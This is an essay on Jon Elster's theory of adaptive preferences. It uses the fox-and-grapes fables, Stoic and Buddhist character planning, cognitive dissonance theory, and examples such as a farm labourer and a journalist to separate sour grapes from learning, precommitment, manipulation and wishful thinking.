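# Sour grapes and character planning: Elster on adaptive preferences, and the case of desires instilled by a persuader

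## The fable, the Stoics and dissonance theory before Elster

An adaptive preference is a preference that someone forms or changes, without intending to, because some options are, or seem, out of reach. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named the idea in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982), which he expanded a year later into a chapter of a book, also called *Sour Grapes*. Philosophers and economists have argued about the idea ever since, mostly because it challenges the natural view that people are well off when they have what they want. Elster took his title and his main example from an old fable about a fox.

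In the fable, a hungry fox jumps for a bunch of grapes, can't reach it, and leaves saying that the grapes are sour. If he means it and no longer wants them at all, has he lost anything?

Elster put this puzzle to utilitarians, who judge laws and policies by how much welfare they produce. Many of them take welfare to be the satisfaction of wants. By that measure, fencing off the vine does the fox no harm, since he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was already convinced that he couldn't have them, so Elster argued that it is difficult to use his preference to justify keeping them from him. Similarly, a woman who grew up where no woman owned land may sincerely have no wish to own any, and an official who asked her what she wanted would conclude that the inheritance law was fine.

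### Phaedrus's fox and La Fontaine's

Phaedrus, who wrote verse fables in Latin in the first century AD, told the story in six lines in *De Vulpe et Uva*. The fox leaps at the grapes with all her strength, fails, and says as she leaves, "Nondum matura es; nolo acerbam sumere." Henry Riley's English version, available from Project Gutenberg, has "They are not ripe yet; I don't like to eat them while sour." Phaedrus then writes that anyone who disparages what they cannot do should apply the example to themselves.

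Phaedrus's Latin for "disparage" is *verbis elevant*, roughly "make light of in words", so he may have thought the fox was saving face and still wanted the grapes as much as ever. English speakers often mean this when they accuse someone of sour grapes. A sincere fox is the more puzzling case and the one that matters here, since a fox who is pretending has plainly lost something and knows it. Phaedrus's six lines also never tell the reader whether the grapes were ripe, so the fox may have been right about them.

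Jean de La Fontaine's French version of 1668 removes that doubt. In Éduscol's *Le renard et les raisins*, a text the French education ministry provides for schools, a fox from Gascony (or, some say, Normandy) is nearly dying of hunger when he sees apparently ripe, red-skinned grapes high on a trellis. He would gladly have eaten them, but he can't reach them, so he declares them too green and good only for *goujats*, which Éduscol glosses as coarse and stupid men. La Fontaine ends with a question rather than a reproof: didn't he do better than to complain?

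Phaedrus held the fox up as a warning, and La Fontaine came close to recommending him. Both reactions are reasonable, because the fox who stops wanting the grapes is spared some misery but also seems to have cheated somehow. The later dispute about adaptive preferences reflects some of this disagreement.

The fox may have acquired a false belief. In that case, he likes ripe grapes as much as ever but wrongly thinks these are unripe, and if he had a ladder and tasted one, he would eat them all. Or his desire may have changed, so that he sees the grapes are ripe but no longer cares for them.

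Taken literally, both fables describe a belief. Phaedrus's fox doesn't want a sour grape, and hardly anyone does, so her taste in grapes may not have changed. Elster noticed this about the French fox, and thought its perception of the grapes had gone wrong. This is slightly awkward for him, because he reserved the term "adaptive preference" for changes in how people value a thing, as opposed to how they see it. The fable that gave the phenomenon its name is therefore a doubtful case of it. Only the French fox's remark about the *goujats* suggests a change in how it values the grapes. That remark is a judgement of what the grapes are worth and who ought to be seen eating them, which tasting them would not refute.

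The puzzle is harder if the fox's desire has changed than if he has a false belief about the grapes. If he has a false belief, people who equate welfare with getting what one wants can count what he would want if he had his facts right. Few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) observes, and correcting for mistakes is the obvious refinement. With his facts right, the fox wants the grapes, so he has lost something by not getting them. If his desire has changed, there is no mistake to correct, because he knows all the relevant facts about the grapes and still doesn't want them. In real life there is no sharp line between the two conditions, and Elster allowed that it may sometimes be hard to say which of them a person is in.

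### Preference, feasible set and second-order desire

Three terms make it possible to state the puzzle more exactly.

A preference is a comparison. Someone prefers X to Y, by their own lights, whether or not X is better in any further sense. This makes a preference different from a desire, which can concern one thing alone. A patient who desires neither of two dental appointments can still prefer the morning one, so as to have it over with. Philosophers write A ≻ B when a person strictly prefers A to B and A ∼ B when the person is indifferent between them. By definition nobody can hold both A ≻ B and B ≻ A at once. So if the fox arrives at the vine with

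grapes ≻ no grapes

and leaves it with

no grapes ≻ grapes,

or merely indifferent, then his ranking really has changed, and one can ask what changed it.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences wholly in terms of choices, with no reference to anything in the mind. But the fox never gets to choose the grapes, so if only his choices count, he has no preference about them that the vine's height could change. Economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most now treat preferences as psychological. Elster's puzzle depends on this view because it concerns how people rank things they cannot get.

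The feasible set consists of the options a person can actually have. A diner with twenty euros can rank every dish on the menu, but her feasible set contains only the dishes that cost twenty euros or less and that the kitchen hasn't run out of. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes preference and feasible set as the economist's traditional apparatus and the basis of what Elster called the thin theory of rationality. In the thin theory, one takes people's wants as given and asks whether they choose well in light of them. In Elster's more demanding broad theory, one also asks whether the wants and beliefs are themselves rational.

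Economists normally treat preferences and the feasible set as separate. Lobster's price affects what the diner orders, but it is assumed not to affect how much she likes lobster. Now suppose she reads the price and discovers that she never much cared for lobster. Her feasible set has altered her preferences. The thin theory gives an economist no grounds to object, since she still orders what she considers the best dish she can afford. She even seems unusually fortunate, because that dish is now her favourite on the whole menu. Explaining what might be wrong with her choice requires the broad theory.

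The last of the three terms, "second-order desire", comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who introduced it in the 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". It means a desire about one's own desires. A lecturer at Pomona College gives students the example of a smoker who has a first-order desire for a cigarette, because of the nicotine, and a second-order desire to be rid of that craving.

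Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, the second-order desires in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He contrasted these with the desire of a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt held that having second-order volitions makes a creature a person, and that freedom of the will lies in bringing one's will into line with them. He added that people may feel the lack of this freedom when they realise that the two agree only by chance and through no doing of their own. Frankfurt was discussing agreement between the will a person has and the will that person wants, but the same worry applies to the diner, who did nothing to make her desires match what she can afford.

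### Wanting less on purpose

Some people do bring it about. The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, taught their pupils to do so, and Epictetus, a former slave who taught in the first and second centuries AD, gave the plainest account of the method. *The Enchiridion* begins by sorting everything into what is in our power and what isn't. Opinion, pursuit, desire, aversion and our own actions in general are in our power, while body, property, reputation and command over others are not. A man who sets his heart on a good reputation depends on his neighbours for his happiness, but nobody can frustrate him if he wants only what is in his power. Epictetus therefore advises his readers, in Thomas Wentworth Higginson's translation of the same work as *The Handbook*, not to insist that events follow their wishes but to "wish them to happen as they do happen", and their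 lives will run smoothly.

In terms of the diner and her menu, Epictetus was telling people to leave the feasible set alone and change their preferences. His advice depends on his claim that desire is in our power. That seems optimistic, since people usually can't stop wanting something just by deciding to. The Stoics' answer was practice. Epictetus told his pupils to begin with small things. If they were fond of a jug, they should remind themselves that it was a jug they were fond of, so that they would be calm when it broke.

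Buddhist teachers also trace suffering to craving and prescribe a long training against it, though they may differ from Frankfurt over what the training is for. Peter Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, contrasts two projects. One can criticize one's desires relentlessly and try to act only on those that pass, which is freedom of the will in roughly Frankfurt's sense. Or one can seek freedom from the will by setting aside all one's desires except compassion. On one interpretation Levine considers, Buddhism means making compassion a habit, with no need to keep asking whether one is compassionate. He thinks the choice between these projects is harmless when the desire is for chocolate chip cookies and serious when the vice is envy or racism. Both projects are deliberate, unlike the fox's change of desire. Someone who meditates every morning so as to crave less knows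 what she is doing and why. Elster accordingly grouped the Buddhists with the Stoics and the followers of Spinoza, who all advocated shaping one's desires intentionally.

Elster placed La Fontaine's poem at the head of the chapter *Sour grapes* in his 1983 book, together with a comment on it by the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Kolm wrote that the fox's "these grapes are too green" would be good Buddhism, except that the fox gets there through an illusion about the object, when he ought to expose the illusion of desire. This is a good objection to a fox with a false belief, but it doesn't apply to one who sees the grapes clearly and has simply stopped wanting them, because he has no illusion about the object. If that fox still differs from a Buddhist, the difference must lie in how each of them came to stop wanting.

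Elster's other epigraph, the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, points to a second difference. The person praying asks for serenity to accept what cannot be changed, courage to change what can, and wisdom to know which is which. The fox never tried to find out whether he could change his situation, for example by looking for a ladder.

### Wanting less without meaning to

The American psychologist Leon Festinger described people who reach something like the Stoics' result without intending to. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), he proposed that two things a person knows or believes are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. The usual example is "I smoke" and "smoking will kill me". Dissonance is unpleasant, and people are driven to reduce it. It grows with the importance of the beliefs involved and the proportion of them that clash.

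Festinger summarised the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962), an article for *Scientific American*. He wrote that dissonance impels people to change their opinions or behaviour, just as hunger impels them to eat, and that they can also distort their perception of the world. The fox could change his behaviour by going back to the vine and jumping again. He could change his opinion of grapes and decide that they are nothing special, which gives the changed desire. Or he could come to see red grapes as green, which gives the false belief. So both sincere foxes may have found peace of mind by escaping the same discomfort, which would help to explain why they are so hard to tell apart.

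Festinger compared dissonance to hunger, but he acknowledged that hunger is usually easier to relieve. There is nearly always something to eat, whereas a person may be stuck with conflicting opinions or behaviour for a long time. Another difference matters more here. A hungry man generally knows that he is hungry and goes to the kitchen for that reason, but someone can reduce dissonance without intending to. After failing to get a job, he may come to see it as dull and believe that he has simply noticed what the job was like.

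It isn't obvious that dissonance theory covers the fox. "I want those grapes" and "I can't reach those grapes" are consistent, and a person who believes both feels disappointment rather than dissonance. To get dissonance in Festinger's sense, one probably has to add something that the fox does, such as walking away from food while starving. Elster did not worry much about this. He wrote of frustration and dissonance more or less together, and he cited Festinger's mechanism as an example of the kind of process he meant. That was prudent, because his argument requires only that some process fits people's wants to their circumstances without their intending it, and it could hold even if Festinger's theory failed.

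Elster therefore had two descriptions of what can look from outside like the same event. A pupil of Epictetus and a disappointed fox may be equally indifferent to grapes, but the pupil worked at it for years, while the fox lost his desire without meaning to after he failed to reach them. A person can also acquire a desire because someone else set out to produce it. Such a desire is planned, like the Stoic's, but not by the person who has it, who may have noticed as little as the fox did. It is harder to classify than the fox's or the Stoic's, and may belong with either or neither.

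## How Elster defined adaptive preferences in 1982 and 1983

Elster defined adaptive preferences in two sentences. He called the phenomenon of sour grapes "adaptive preference formation" or "adaptive preference change", and he called any preference shaped by that process an adaptive preference. This defines the term by the example of the fox in the fable, but doesn't settle which features of the fox's case matter. He devoted the first part of his 1982 essay to that question.

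Elster's remark about the fox's conviction that he couldn't have the grapes suggests that adaptive preferences depend on what someone believes is available, since a conviction can be wrong. A fox who overlooks a ladder can form an adaptive preference even though the grapes are in his feasible set, and a fox who hasn't yet noticed how high the vine is can't form one. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explicitly defines a preference as adaptive when the person has it because they believe certain options are unavailable, rather than because of, say, the qualities of the options that remain. Suppose a girl can't get into the violin class and takes up the oboe. If she comes to prefer the oboe for its sound, her preference isn't adaptive, but it is if she actually prefers it because the violin class was full, whatever she says about the sound.

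The definition also leaves open how far the fox's desires have to change. In his preface to the 2016 edition of the book, Richard Holton distinguished a fox who merely stops wanting the grapes from one who comes to want not to eat them. Only the second fox satisfies a desire by walking away, but both escape frustration, and both seem to be cases of what Elster had in mind.

Other writers have used the term more broadly. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, applies it to preferences formed in response to circumstances and opportunities, typically when people scale back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. That seems to cover a runner who thinks hard about her times and gives up on the Olympics, though Elster's notion excludes her if she revised her ambitions deliberately. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats his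 notion as one type of adaptation, which happens unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of cognitive dissonance. Elster noted that Cyert and DeGroot had written of "adaptive utility" in 1975, but they meant something closer to learning, and he knew of no economists who had discussed what he was describing.

He hardly touched the definition when he turned the essay into a chapter of the 1983 book, and in the preface Elster called the essay a "slightly different version" of that chapter. What he did in both was to compare sour grapes with its opposite and then with several processes that people easily confuse with it, because they have a similar cause, such as the relief of frustration, or a similar effect, namely wants that fit what is possible. In 1982 there were five of these, and he summed up the differences in a single paragraph:

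| Similar process | How adaptive preference formation differs, according to Elster | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It is reversible | A farm labourer moves to the city, finds out what life there is like and comes to prefer it |
| Precommitment | It is an effect of a restricted feasible set, not a cause of one | A couple marry so that leaving will be harder |
| Manipulation | It is endogenous: the change starts in the person, not in someone else's design | Rulers set out to make their subjects content with little |
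| Character planning | It is causal: the person doesn't direct it | A Stoic trains himself to want less |
| Wishful thinking | It changes how the person evaluates the situation, not how they perceive it | An employee misses a promotion and tells himself that his superiors fear his ability |

Manipulation and character planning need a longer treatment than the rest because they raise the hardest questions about who or what produced a desire. The other three comparisons, and the comparison with the opposite case, show that Elster's short definition left much to be worked out.

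### London, Paris and forbidden fruit

Elster considered what he called counteradaptive preference formation the exact reverse of sour grapes. What a person can have still shapes what he wants, but he wants it less because he can have it and wants what he can't have more, as in the proverb that forbidden fruit is sweet. For example, a man living in Paris would rather live in London, but once he moves to London he would rather live in Paris.

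Such people are awkward for anyone who measures welfare by satisfied wants. Suppose a woman wants to taste a fruit only because she is not allowed to, and will stop wanting it once she may have it. Elster argued that an ordinal utilitarian, who knows how each person ranks the options but not how much satisfaction each option brings, can't tell whether she loses anything when the fruit is kept from her or gains anything when she is given it. He counted that against the theory. Still, he thought counteradaptive preferences less troublesome for ethics than adaptive ones, because they create no conflict between autonomy and welfare. Presumably he meant that curing the man of always wanting the other city would make him both more autonomous and happier, whereas curing the fox of sour grapes would make him more autonomous but leave him wanting grapes he can't have. In a footnote, Elster allowed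 that restlessness might be useful in the long run, since people who always want something else have a reason to keep trying.

Mongin objected that London and Paris are not the mirror image of the fox. Decision theorists distinguish the states the world may be in (*E*), the actions open to the person (*A*), and the consequences the person ranks (*C*). A person's ranking of *C* may depend on *A*, on *E*, or on both. The fox's ranking depends on *A*, since the height of the vine matters to him only because it removes an action, eating the grapes. The traveller has the same actions open to him in both cities, because he can always leave one for the other, and only his state differs. So the feasible set can't be what turns him against Paris when he is there.

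Mongin thought the true counterpart to the fox was in another saying Elster used, that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence. A fence does at least restrict what one can have. But Elster used the saying as an example of misperception, in which the grass looks greener than it is, so it has the same defect as the fable. Forbidden fruit seems a better example than either, since someone can see the fruit exactly as it is and want it only because it is forbidden.

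Elster anticipated some of this late in the 1982 essay. He remarked that it may be more natural to think of preferences as depending on a person's state than on the feasible set, but replied that the distinction is only conceptual. Living in the city is a state, but it has its own feasible set, which includes many kinds of city life and no kinds of farming. That reply is fair as long as moving is difficult. It doesn't work for the example of London and Paris, because a Parisian who can leave tomorrow has both cities in the feasible set all along.

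### Choosing one's own constraints

Precommitment is Elster's word for deliberately restricting one's own feasible set. His 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* took its title from the standard example, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster presented the two books as a pair. People sometimes choose their constraints, as Ulysses did, and constraints sometimes shape the preferences behind a choice, as they did for the fox. Both cases depart from the usual view among economists, who had thought of an action as a free choice within fixed constraints.

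When a person's best available option is also the one they would choose from a much wider range, it can be hard to tell from outside whether they adapted to the narrow range or knew what they wanted and deliberately excluded the rest. Elster observed that some people marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, while others refuse to marry because they want to be sure that their love isn't a product of having no way out. He doubted that anyone could have both assurances. A barrier to leaving on a whim also makes it harder for a couple to know that they are staying together for good reasons.

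Elster then added a complication. A couple may marry because they love each other, and years later they may still love each other because they are married, in the sense that their feelings would have changed if they had been free to leave. That dependence makes their preference for each other adaptive, even though the preference has never changed. So one can't find adaptive preferences just by looking for people who have changed their minds. Elster's summary, that an adaptive preference is the effect of a restriction and not its cause, has to apply to a preference at a given time, because the same preference can cause the restriction in one year and depend on it ten years later.

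Mongin pointed out that the two processes often occur together, since any deliberate restriction of the feasible set may cause an unintended adaptation. In one of his examples, a soldier asks for a posting to the front. He is binding himself, as Ulysses did, and once there he may stop minding danger, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes. If he asked for the posting hoping that combat would make him brave, he is also engaged in character planning, because he is using an unconscious process to carry out a conscious plan.

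The direction of causation matters most in politics. Elster took from Paul Veyne, a French historian who had studied relations of authority in the ancient world, the idea that subjects may come to glorify their rulers out of sour grapes. On Elster's account the submission comes first and the praise follows, though an observer who heard the praise might conclude that the subjects had wanted a master all along and had in effect chosen to submit. They may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but doing so doesn't create the oppression. I think this is the essay's most important use of the contrast with precommitment, because the subjects' contentment would be a much better defence of their rulers if the desire for a master had come first.

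### Missing a promotion

Wishful thinking and rationalisation relieve frustration by changing how a person perceives the situation. Elster contrasted them with sour grapes using the example of an employee who doesn't get the promotion he coveted. The employee can tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which misperceives the situation. He can decide that the top job isn't worth having anyway, which is sour grapes because it changes what he wants without distorting the facts. Or he can rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job allows, which Elster counted as character planning.

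Wishful thinking can produce true beliefs. An employee may believe that he is about to be promoted, have excellent evidence for it, and be right, yet hold the belief only because it is pleasant. He would have believed it without the evidence. This is also why Elster distinguished wishful thinking from self-deception, which involves hiding a known truth from oneself. The employee has no such truth to hide. Adaptive preferences are similar. A man who missed the top job may think it isn't worth having only because he missed it, even if he is right. Examining a belief or preference by itself therefore won't show how it arose.

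Wishful thinking and sour grapes both make people feel better in the short run. Elster argued that their effects can differ in the long run, and he took his evidence from *The American Soldier*, Samuel Stouffer's 1949 study of the US Army. Stouffer reported that soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where the chances of promotion were good, the opposite of what one would expect.

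The sociologist Robert Merton attributed the finding to excessive hopes. In his view, where many people are promoted, everyone expects to be, and those who aren't are disappointed. Others traced the frustration to rational expectations. Elster suggested that the soldiers might instead differ in what they wanted. Where promotion is rare, or seems to go by favour, soldiers may stop wanting it. Once it becomes frequent enough and depends on rules that apply to everyone alike, they start to want it again and mind not having it. He called this a release from adaptive preferences.

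Elster offered his explanation only as a possibility, and the correlation doesn't show whether his or Merton's is correct. To find out, one would have to ask soldiers both how likely they thought promotion was and how much they wanted it. If Merton was right, the frustrated soldiers would have overestimated their chances. If Elster was right, they would have wanted promotion more than soldiers elsewhere did, even when they judged their chances correctly.

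The difference affects which frustration a utilitarian may discount. Elster was willing to let the utilitarian discount frustration that comes from an unreasonable forecast, since it arguably results from a mistake. Wanting more involves no mistake, so discounting the frustration it causes requires judging some wants to be better than others, and the standard theory gives no way of doing so.

### The labourer who moves to the city

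Farm labourers sometimes earn less than factory workers for long periods, partly because it is hard to move between regions. A labourer may also prefer the country, and stay there for a lower wage, because he likes being his own master or likes things that are cheaper there. On the usual view, moving him to the city would make both him and society worse off, other things being equal.

The economist Amartya Sen had questioned this in 1975. He wrote that preferences about where to live usually come from past experience, so a man's initial reluctance to move doesn't show that he will always dislike the city. Elster read this as approving the move if the labourer would be glad of it afterwards. He then asked why the labourer would be glad. The labourer might have learned what city life is like, or he might have got used to it and resigned himself, which would be an adaptive preference.

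To tell which, Elster proposed to imagine sending him back. Before the move, the labourer's ranking is

country ≻ city,

and after it,

city ≻ country.

If he learned something, he should still prefer the city when he is back on the farm, because going home doesn't erase what he knows. If he had only adapted, he should adapt again and return to his first ranking.

Utilitarians can account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. Elster imagined a government that did this by letting everyone experiment with new ways of living before committing themselves. He had a reservation, which he credited to Bernard Williams, that people brought up in the country every second year would choose with better information but have less character. Adaptation is a more serious problem for utilitarians. If the labourer comes to prefer whichever place he is in,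 then Sen's argument, as Elster read it, would justify moving him to the city and equally justify moving him back, so his preferences would no longer guide the decision.

Reversibility is supposed to show whether the labourer's later contentment counts as evidence. Yet Elster conceded that irreversibility is neither sufficient nor exactly necessary for concluding that someone has learned. It isn't sufficient because some addictions are also irreversible. A labourer who still craved the city after his return might have learned how good it was, or he might be addicted to it. Colburn notes that in the 1983 book Elster listed addiction separately among the processes he distinguished from sour grapes. According to Mongin, the book treats habit and learning as two kinds of irreversible change that look alike from outside, and Elster had to introduce the idea of a divided self to distinguish them.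 That idea may well be right, but the need for it means that reversibility alone wasn't enough.

Irreversibility isn't necessary for a preference to count as learned, because people can lose what they learned. Elster said it was easy to think of ways this could happen but didn't list any. Forgetting is an obvious one. After fifteen years back on the farm, a labourer who had discovered the pleasures of the theatre might barely remember them and no longer miss them, which would reverse the preference he had learned.

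Elster's own account of what happens when the feasible set changes raises a further difficulty. He held that a person with adaptive preferences may then either adapt to the new set or be released from adaptation altogether. He took it as proof of release if the thing the person most wants is now outside the feasible set. Suppose a labourer who adapted to the city goes back to the farm, finds that he can't leave again, and still wants the city. By Elster's test for release, he has escaped from adaptation, but by the test of reversibility he looks like someone who never adapted in the first place. An observer would have to know something else about him to choose between these descriptions.

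The test also works poorly for lifelong preferences. Elster defined adaptive preference formation as well as change, and someone who has only ever known one situation has no earlier ranking to return to. The woman who grew up where no woman owned land, for example, has no wish to own any. If the law changes and she acquires a field and comes to value it, she may have been released from sour grapes, or she may have learned what owning a field is like. If she still doesn't want one, that could be her settled taste, or a resignation that has outlasted its cause, since sour grapes need not wear off promptly. In discussing the labourer, Elster wrote only that resignation *permits* a reversal, which is more cautious than his summary's flat statement that adaptive preference formation is reversible.

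An official deciding whether to move the labourer can't wait to see what the move back would make him want. The official can only predict that the labourer will come to like the city, and that prediction is the same whether the labourer would do so by learning or by giving in.

Reversibility is therefore better treated as evidence of an adaptive preference than as part of its definition. If a man's preferences reverse every time he moves, he probably isn't learning much. But the underlying question, in Colburn's formulation, is whether he prefers the city for something he found there or because the farm is closed to him. A labourer who has learned something should be able to say what he found when asked, but a resigned labourer might give the same answer.

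## Character planning and change "behind the back"

In his 1982 essay, Elster wrote that wanting many things one can't possibly have is very hard to live with. People can escape this state by coming to want less, which Elster thought could happen in two ways. Their wants can change through a process they don't direct, which produces adaptive preferences, or they can set out to change their own wants, which he called character planning. Both routes can lead to the same preference.

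### A journalist and two newspapers

A young journalist applies for a job at a national newspaper, which turns her down. She takes a job with a weekly paper in her home town instead, but for now her ranking is still

national paper ≻ local weekly,

and she minds a good deal.

Suppose she does nothing about it. For the first few weeks it hurts to see the national paper on a newsstand. It hurts less when she thinks of the night shifts there, or of a friend on the staff whose articles are cut by half, and over the months these thoughts come more readily. After a year she no longer wants the job, though she never intended to put herself off it. If anyone asks why, she sincerely gives the night shifts as her reason.

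In Elster's terms, the journalist was under a tension and escaped it through a causal mechanism such as Festinger's reduction of dissonance. Elster thought that "something like a drive" regulates such a process, meaning a push towards less frustration that isn't a conscious want. She would no doubt have liked to feel better, but she didn't choose her thoughts for that purpose.

Suppose instead that she notices how unhappy she is and asks herself why. The weekly is a good paper, and she decides that she is unhappy because she constantly compares it with the national one. She would like to be a person who enjoys the job she has, and she acts on this second-order desire. She knows that she gets interested in anything she has to explain to other people, so she asks to cover the town council. She also stops reading the national paper at breakfast. After a year she no longer wants to work for the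 national paper.

Either way, her ranking is now

local weekly ≻ national paper.

In the second version of the story, unlike the first, the journalist perceives that she is frustrated and understands why. Elster thought that a person who understood why they were frustrated could deliberately change their wants to satisfy more of them. He found this idea among the Stoics and the Buddhists, in psychological theories of self-control, and in what the American economist Thomas Schelling called "egonomics", the art of managing oneself.

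### What "causal" means

Elster called adaptive preference formation a causal process that takes place "behind my back", and contrasted it with the intentional shaping of desires. The word "causal" is misleading here, because the planner's new preference also has causes, including her second-order desire and the council meetings. As Colburn points out, planning seems to be "purely causal" in any sense that adaptation is, unless planners somehow escape physical determinism, and Elster offered no argument that they do.

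Elster almost certainly didn't believe that intentional processes aren't causal. Mongin notes that Elster accepted the American philosopher Donald Davidson's thesis that a person's reasons for acting are also causes of the action. On that view, an intentional process is one kind of causal process, so by "causal" Elster must have meant something like "merely causal".

The planner's wish to enjoy her job causes her to ask for the council beat by giving her a reason to ask, which she could tell her editor. In the other version, her pain causes her to think about night shifts, and doing so relieves the pain, but that relief isn't her reason for thinking about them. Under the "behind the back" criterion, a preference is therefore adaptive rather than planned if it results from a causal process that the person didn't direct.

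The phrase "behind my back" also suggests that the person doesn't know what is happening. Someone who doesn't know about a process usually isn't directing it, but a person can know about a process and still not direct it. A friend might tell the journalist that she is talking herself out of wanting the job, and she might agree and carry on as before. Elster's contrast between drives and second-order desires suggests that her preference would still be adaptive, since she has formed no desire about what to want.

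Elster was hostile to explanations that would credit her with an unconscious plan. Mongin quotes him as writing that eliminating the Freudian unconscious as a theoretical entity was "a highly desirable goal". Holton describes a drive, in Elster's sense, as a blind causal mechanism that pulls the fox's desires into accord with the world, so it isn't a plan that people hide from themselves.

Elster had a further reason to insist on a mechanism. He persistently criticized functional explanations in the social sciences, which explain something by its good effects. Mongin reports that Elster allowed such explanations in biology, because natural selection shows how an organ's benefits to an animal's ancestors account for its having the organ, but knew of nothing comparable for social institutions. By this standard, it isn't enough to say that people come to want less because wanting less is good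 for them. Yet Elster wrote something close to that in 1982, when he explained oppressed people's contentment by its being good for them, since they would find frustration intolerable.

The drive is supposed to fill this gap. If the journalist's mind returns more readily to thoughts that relieve the pain than to others, the relief helps cause the change in what she wants, even if nobody intended it. That would be a legitimate causal explanation, but Elster mostly named the mechanism instead of describing it and left the details to Festinger.

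### Wanting whatever is out of reach

Elster used counteradaptive preferences, such as those of the man who could never be content with either Paris or London, to answer the objection that a "drive" is just a second-order desire that someone hasn't put into words. He argued that nobody could choose to have such preferences, so no second-order desire can explain them. They must come from "some kind of perverse drive", which he said has the person rather than the other way around.

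Later in the essay he gave a more extreme case, which he took from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. Someone obsessed with novelty accepts a series of changes, each of which seems an improvement, and ends up ruined. In Elster's illustration the person has amounts of two goods and always welcomes a change that gives them more of whichever they have less of:

(1/2, 3/2) → (3/4, 1/2) → (1/4, 3/4) → (3/8, 1/4)

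They gain some of the first good at the first step, some of the second good at the second step, and so on, while their total holding falls from 2 to 5/8.

It is hard to imagine anyone cultivating a taste like that, but milder cases are less clear. A runner might train herself never to be satisfied with her last time because she expects to run faster that way. Elster agreed with Leibniz that restlessness is essential to the happiness of creatures, and he thought that people planning their own characters should leave themselves with some wants beyond their means. So people could sometimes choose to want what they lack. But Elster needed only one clear case to show that some preferences change without a second-order desire behind the change, and the person who trades themselves into ruin is a good one.

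Counteradaptive preferences give some reason to believe in drives, but other evidence is needed to show that a drive was at work in a particular case of sour grapes. Elster explained sour grapes by a drive that relieves frustration, which can't be the same as a drive that keeps people permanently dissatisfied. A person could also sensibly choose to stop wanting grapes that are out of reach, as Epictetus would have advised.

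### Where the two routes usually end

Elster suggested that the results might provide some. He thought that adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people with what he called "excessive rather than proper meekness", an observation he credited to Veyne.

Suppose a regional daily, smaller than the national paper but much larger than the weekly, would be glad to hire the journalist. If her preferences have adapted, she may have lost interest in all large newspapers and never apply. If she has instead planned her character, she can in principle match her wants to exactly what she can have. She can also deliberately leave a gap between the two, as Elster advised, perhaps by still wanting a prize for local reporting that she will probably never win.

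Near the end of the essay, Elster offered a partial explanation of overshooting. He thought that where few people rise in society, everyone tends to underestimate their chances, putting them at zero, and then to fit their wants to what they believe is possible. If that is right, some overshooting comes from a false belief about the feasible set, and character planners can have false beliefs too. A journalist who wrongly thought that no daily newspaper would hire her could plan carefully and still end up too meek.

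The other typical difference is that people who adapt downgrade what they can't have, while planners try to upgrade what they can have. Elster's example was a man in an imperfect marriage, who can either dwell on the defects of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

Some invented figures show why it matters. Let the numbers stand for how much satisfaction the journalist would get from each job:

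| | National paper | Local weekly |
|---|---|---|
| When the national paper turns her down | 10 | 6 |
| After she downgrades the national paper | 4 | 6 |
| After she upgrades the weekly | 10 | 11 |

Both changes reverse her ranking and end her frustration, since she now has the job she likes best. But her job at the weekly gives her 6 if she has downgraded the other job and 11 if she has upgraded her own, a difference that her ranking alone does not show. Elster therefore held that planning leaves a person "cardinally better off".

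These tendencies have exceptions. Parents who fail to get their child into one school often grow fond of the school that had a place, without trying to, and they may think no worse of the first. Planners sometimes downgrade, as Epictetus's pupils did when they practised on their jugs.

Elster wrote that, in general, one can tell adaptive preferences from character planning "only by looking into the actual process of want formation", so he did not rest the distinction on either tendency. This is probably the most important point in his account of the distinction, because it means that two people can have the same wants, with the same intensity, and differ in whether those wants are adaptive.

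It also makes the distinction hard to apply. A few pages later Elster conceded that direct evidence about the process is usually unavailable. Asking the journalist might not help much. If she adapted, she will talk about night shifts. If she planned, she may by now be so absorbed in the council's affairs that she talks only about those, and she may have half forgotten that she set out to enjoy them. In both cases she gives sincere reasons for her preference but leaves out how she came to have it.

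### States that people can't aim at

By 1983 Elster had become less confident about how much character planning could achieve. In the book's preface, he wrote that it partly corrected his earlier "overly enthusiastic" use of the idea that people can choose their own character. He now saw hubris in the view that one can be the master of one's soul, because some states of mind cannot be reached by aiming at them.

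In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, a chapter of the same book, Elster (1983) defined such states as those that can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Trying to bring one about prevents it. Spontaneity was one of his examples. Holton's preface mentions the novelist Stendhal, who wanted to be natural, and the insomniac, who makes things worse by trying to sleep. Stendhal's problem is conceptual, because a carefully worked-up manner isn't natural. The insomniac's problem is only a fact about how people work, since there could have been creatures who fell asleep whenever they tried.

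Elster thought that people make two mistakes about by-product states. One, the moral fallacy, is to try to bring them about because they are worth having. The other, the intellectual fallacy, is to see that someone is in such a state and infer that they got there on purpose, when its presence is really a sign that they didn't try. A reader of Epictetus who meets a serene old man may assume that he trained himself to be serene. Perhaps he did, but perhaps he just spent forty years absorbed in growing vegetables. (Elster also applied the idea to rulers who would like to make their subjects content.)

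The old gardener is hard to fit into a simple division between drives and plans. He may never have had enough frustration for a drive to relieve, and he didn't plan to be serene. People acquire many preferences in a similar way, by getting interested in something. So showing that a preference wasn't planned isn't enough to show that it is sour grapes. Elster can accept this, since he never held that every preference must be either adaptive or planned.

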